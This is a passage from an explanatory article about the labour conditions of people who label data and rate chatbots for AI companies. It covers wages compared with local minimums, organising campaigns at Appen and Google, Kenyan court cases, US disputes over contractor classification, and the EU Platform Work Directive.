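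Workers who can't identify their project also can't find out whether another vendor pays more for the same job. Advertised pay varies more than fourfold between platforms, so not knowing could be costly. In the United States, federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay but excludes independent contractors, who also have the least information. Clients have good reason to keep test questions secret, because a test becomes useless once its questions leak, but that reason doesn't apply to wages.

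### Whether low pay is exploitation

The work is arguably exploitative because clients pay low prices that workers can't afford to refuse. GIZ links the growth of data work in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa to high youth unemployment and weak regulation. AFP reports that the sociologist Antonio Casilli found labellers are mostly aged 18 to 30 and earn little relative to their education. Yang reports that companies in China want experienced annotators to stay but pay too little to keep them, so some have turned to local government schemes that support disabled people, who are less likely to quit because they may have nowhere else to go.

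Defenders reply that workers take these jobs because the alternatives are worse, and that they value the flexibility. A union helped run the American survey, but its results support the claim about flexibility. A third of respondents reported a disability, and several described remote work as the only kind they could do. One mother evaluated content while her daughter napped. Many respondents wanted to keep their jobs on better terms.

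Both sides can be right, because a deal may leave a worker better off than no deal and still take unfair advantage of their position. It is more useful to ask how the pay compares with local wages, how many hours of work it really covers, and whether the buyer could pay more.

Labellers' pay compares unevenly with local wages. Perrigo noted that when Sama's junior labellers were taking home $1.32 an hour, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama because only the first figure is after tax, but it doesn't suggest that the company paid generously. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI told Equal Times in 2025 that they earned less than the legal minimum. The research project Fairwork had rated four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list, and only two of those four guaranteed the local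 minimum wage. Appen, one of the vendors, told SOMO that new rates ensure the minimum wage for everyone, and Scale AI said that its safeguards do the same.

The lowest-paid workers in Yang's sample earned as little as A$6 a day (about US$4), which did not cover daily expenses. Specialists could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, though tasks at those rates were rare. The specialists' complaint was about the terms of their work rather than low pay.

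A platform that guarantees the minimum wage for time spent on tasks may still pay less than that per hour over the whole working day, once unpaid waiting and training are included. Workers who need the money also have limited flexibility, because although they can decline any task, their hours depend on when tasks become available.

The critics' strongest argument is that buyers have market power over vendors. Silva reports that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while Amazon seems to use 18 vendors and Google 15. That makes it hard for a vendor to insist on a higher price. Yet the clients could afford one. Doubling the lowest take-home pay at Sama would have raised the price OpenAI paid by only about 11%, so it is hard to argue that the jobs exist only because they pay so little.

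The defenders still have a good argument against raising pay at only one vendor or in only one country, because clients can move the work elsewhere. That argument is much weaker against a rule that binds every vendor a client uses. Higher pay would also strengthen the case for automating the simplest tasks, though software is taking over many of those anyway.

### What organising has achieved

Google's raters in the United States won a raise after complaints and a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union. Pay for those employed through Appen rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour, worth $130 a week before tax to someone with 29 paid hours. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and its workforce by at least 100 direct employees, but nobody has published how many raters lost work.

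Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would transfer the work to new suppliers. The order of events doesn't prove that Appen lost the contract because of the raise, but it shows the limits of bargaining with a vendor. The raise could last only as long as the contract, which Google was free to end. The map editors in Bothell had faced the same problem when they tried to keep working from home.

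Later campaigns have achieved less. GlobalLogic workers who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions, according to press reports from September 2025. In January 2026, staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work for Meta includes AI training, went on strike for union recognition, higher wages and better redundancy terms. Kenyan annotators have formed the Data Labelers Association.

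### Courts and labour law

Kenyan workers have also gone to court. The best-known cases come from people who moderated Facebook posts for outsourcing firms. Meta argued that it was not responsible for these workers, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue it in Kenya. The court did not decide whether Meta was liable. A ruling that a foreign client shares responsibility for a vendor's staff would also matter to annotators, who often work under the same arrangement and sometimes for the same vendor.

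In the United States the main legal dispute is about whether workers are employees or independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage or overtime. Moneywise mentions open cases over whether companies have wrongly classified AI trainers as contractors, and complaints by Mercor's workers about intrusive surveillance. A company that sets hours and monitors every keystroke will find it harder to argue that its workers run their own businesses. California goes further and presumes that workers are employees unless the company can show, among other things, that they do work outside its usual business. An annotation company would probably struggle to show this about its annotators, though the state exempts some licensed professionals, such as lawyers and doctors.

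Winning such a case would not help most of the people in the American survey, because about 80% of them were already employees. They have trouble getting the rights they already have. A rater in Ohio explained that the company "suggests" training instead of requiring it, which lets it avoid paying for the time. In 2024 Intercept Brasil reported that a platform Google used made its contractors waive their right to collective legal action.

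The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses classification more directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A second set of rules, which also covers people who really are self-employed, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account and entitles the worker to an explanation. These rules would have helped the Outlier worker who was locked out for three months, if that worker lived in the EU.

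Annotators had to lobby for attention while the directive was under discussion, because the debate centred on drivers and couriers. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports that a panel of them presented their grievances at a forum in the European Parliament in February 2024, and that the unions there took up their demands. The directive covers work done in the EU even when the platform is American. How well it works will depend on national courts and inspectors, who have far more experience with delivery riders than with people grading chatbots at home.

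The International Labour Organization (ILO) has been drafting global standards for platform work, which Silva hopes will cover annotators. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

| Measure | Annotators it could help | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan court cases | Outsourced staff in Kenya, indirectly | Whether the client shares liability |
| US classification cases | Contractors of the companies sued | Minimum wage and overtime |
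| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers in the EU | Employment status, suspensions |
| GDPR complaints | Outlier workers in the EU | Tracking and identity checks |
| ILO convention | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Minimum standards |

The directive and the American cases do little for an employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi or Manila, who already has an employment contract but little bargaining power. Clients could help such workers through their contracts with these firms. Amazon says its supply chain standards apply to all suppliers, Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically, and a Microsoft assessment identified low wages and unpaid labour as risks in its supply chain. But when Amazon screens the annotation vendors it recommends to cloud customers, it checks their cybersecurity and whether their employees have signed non-disclosure agreements. Silva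 found no sign that Amazon checks how the vendors treat those employees.
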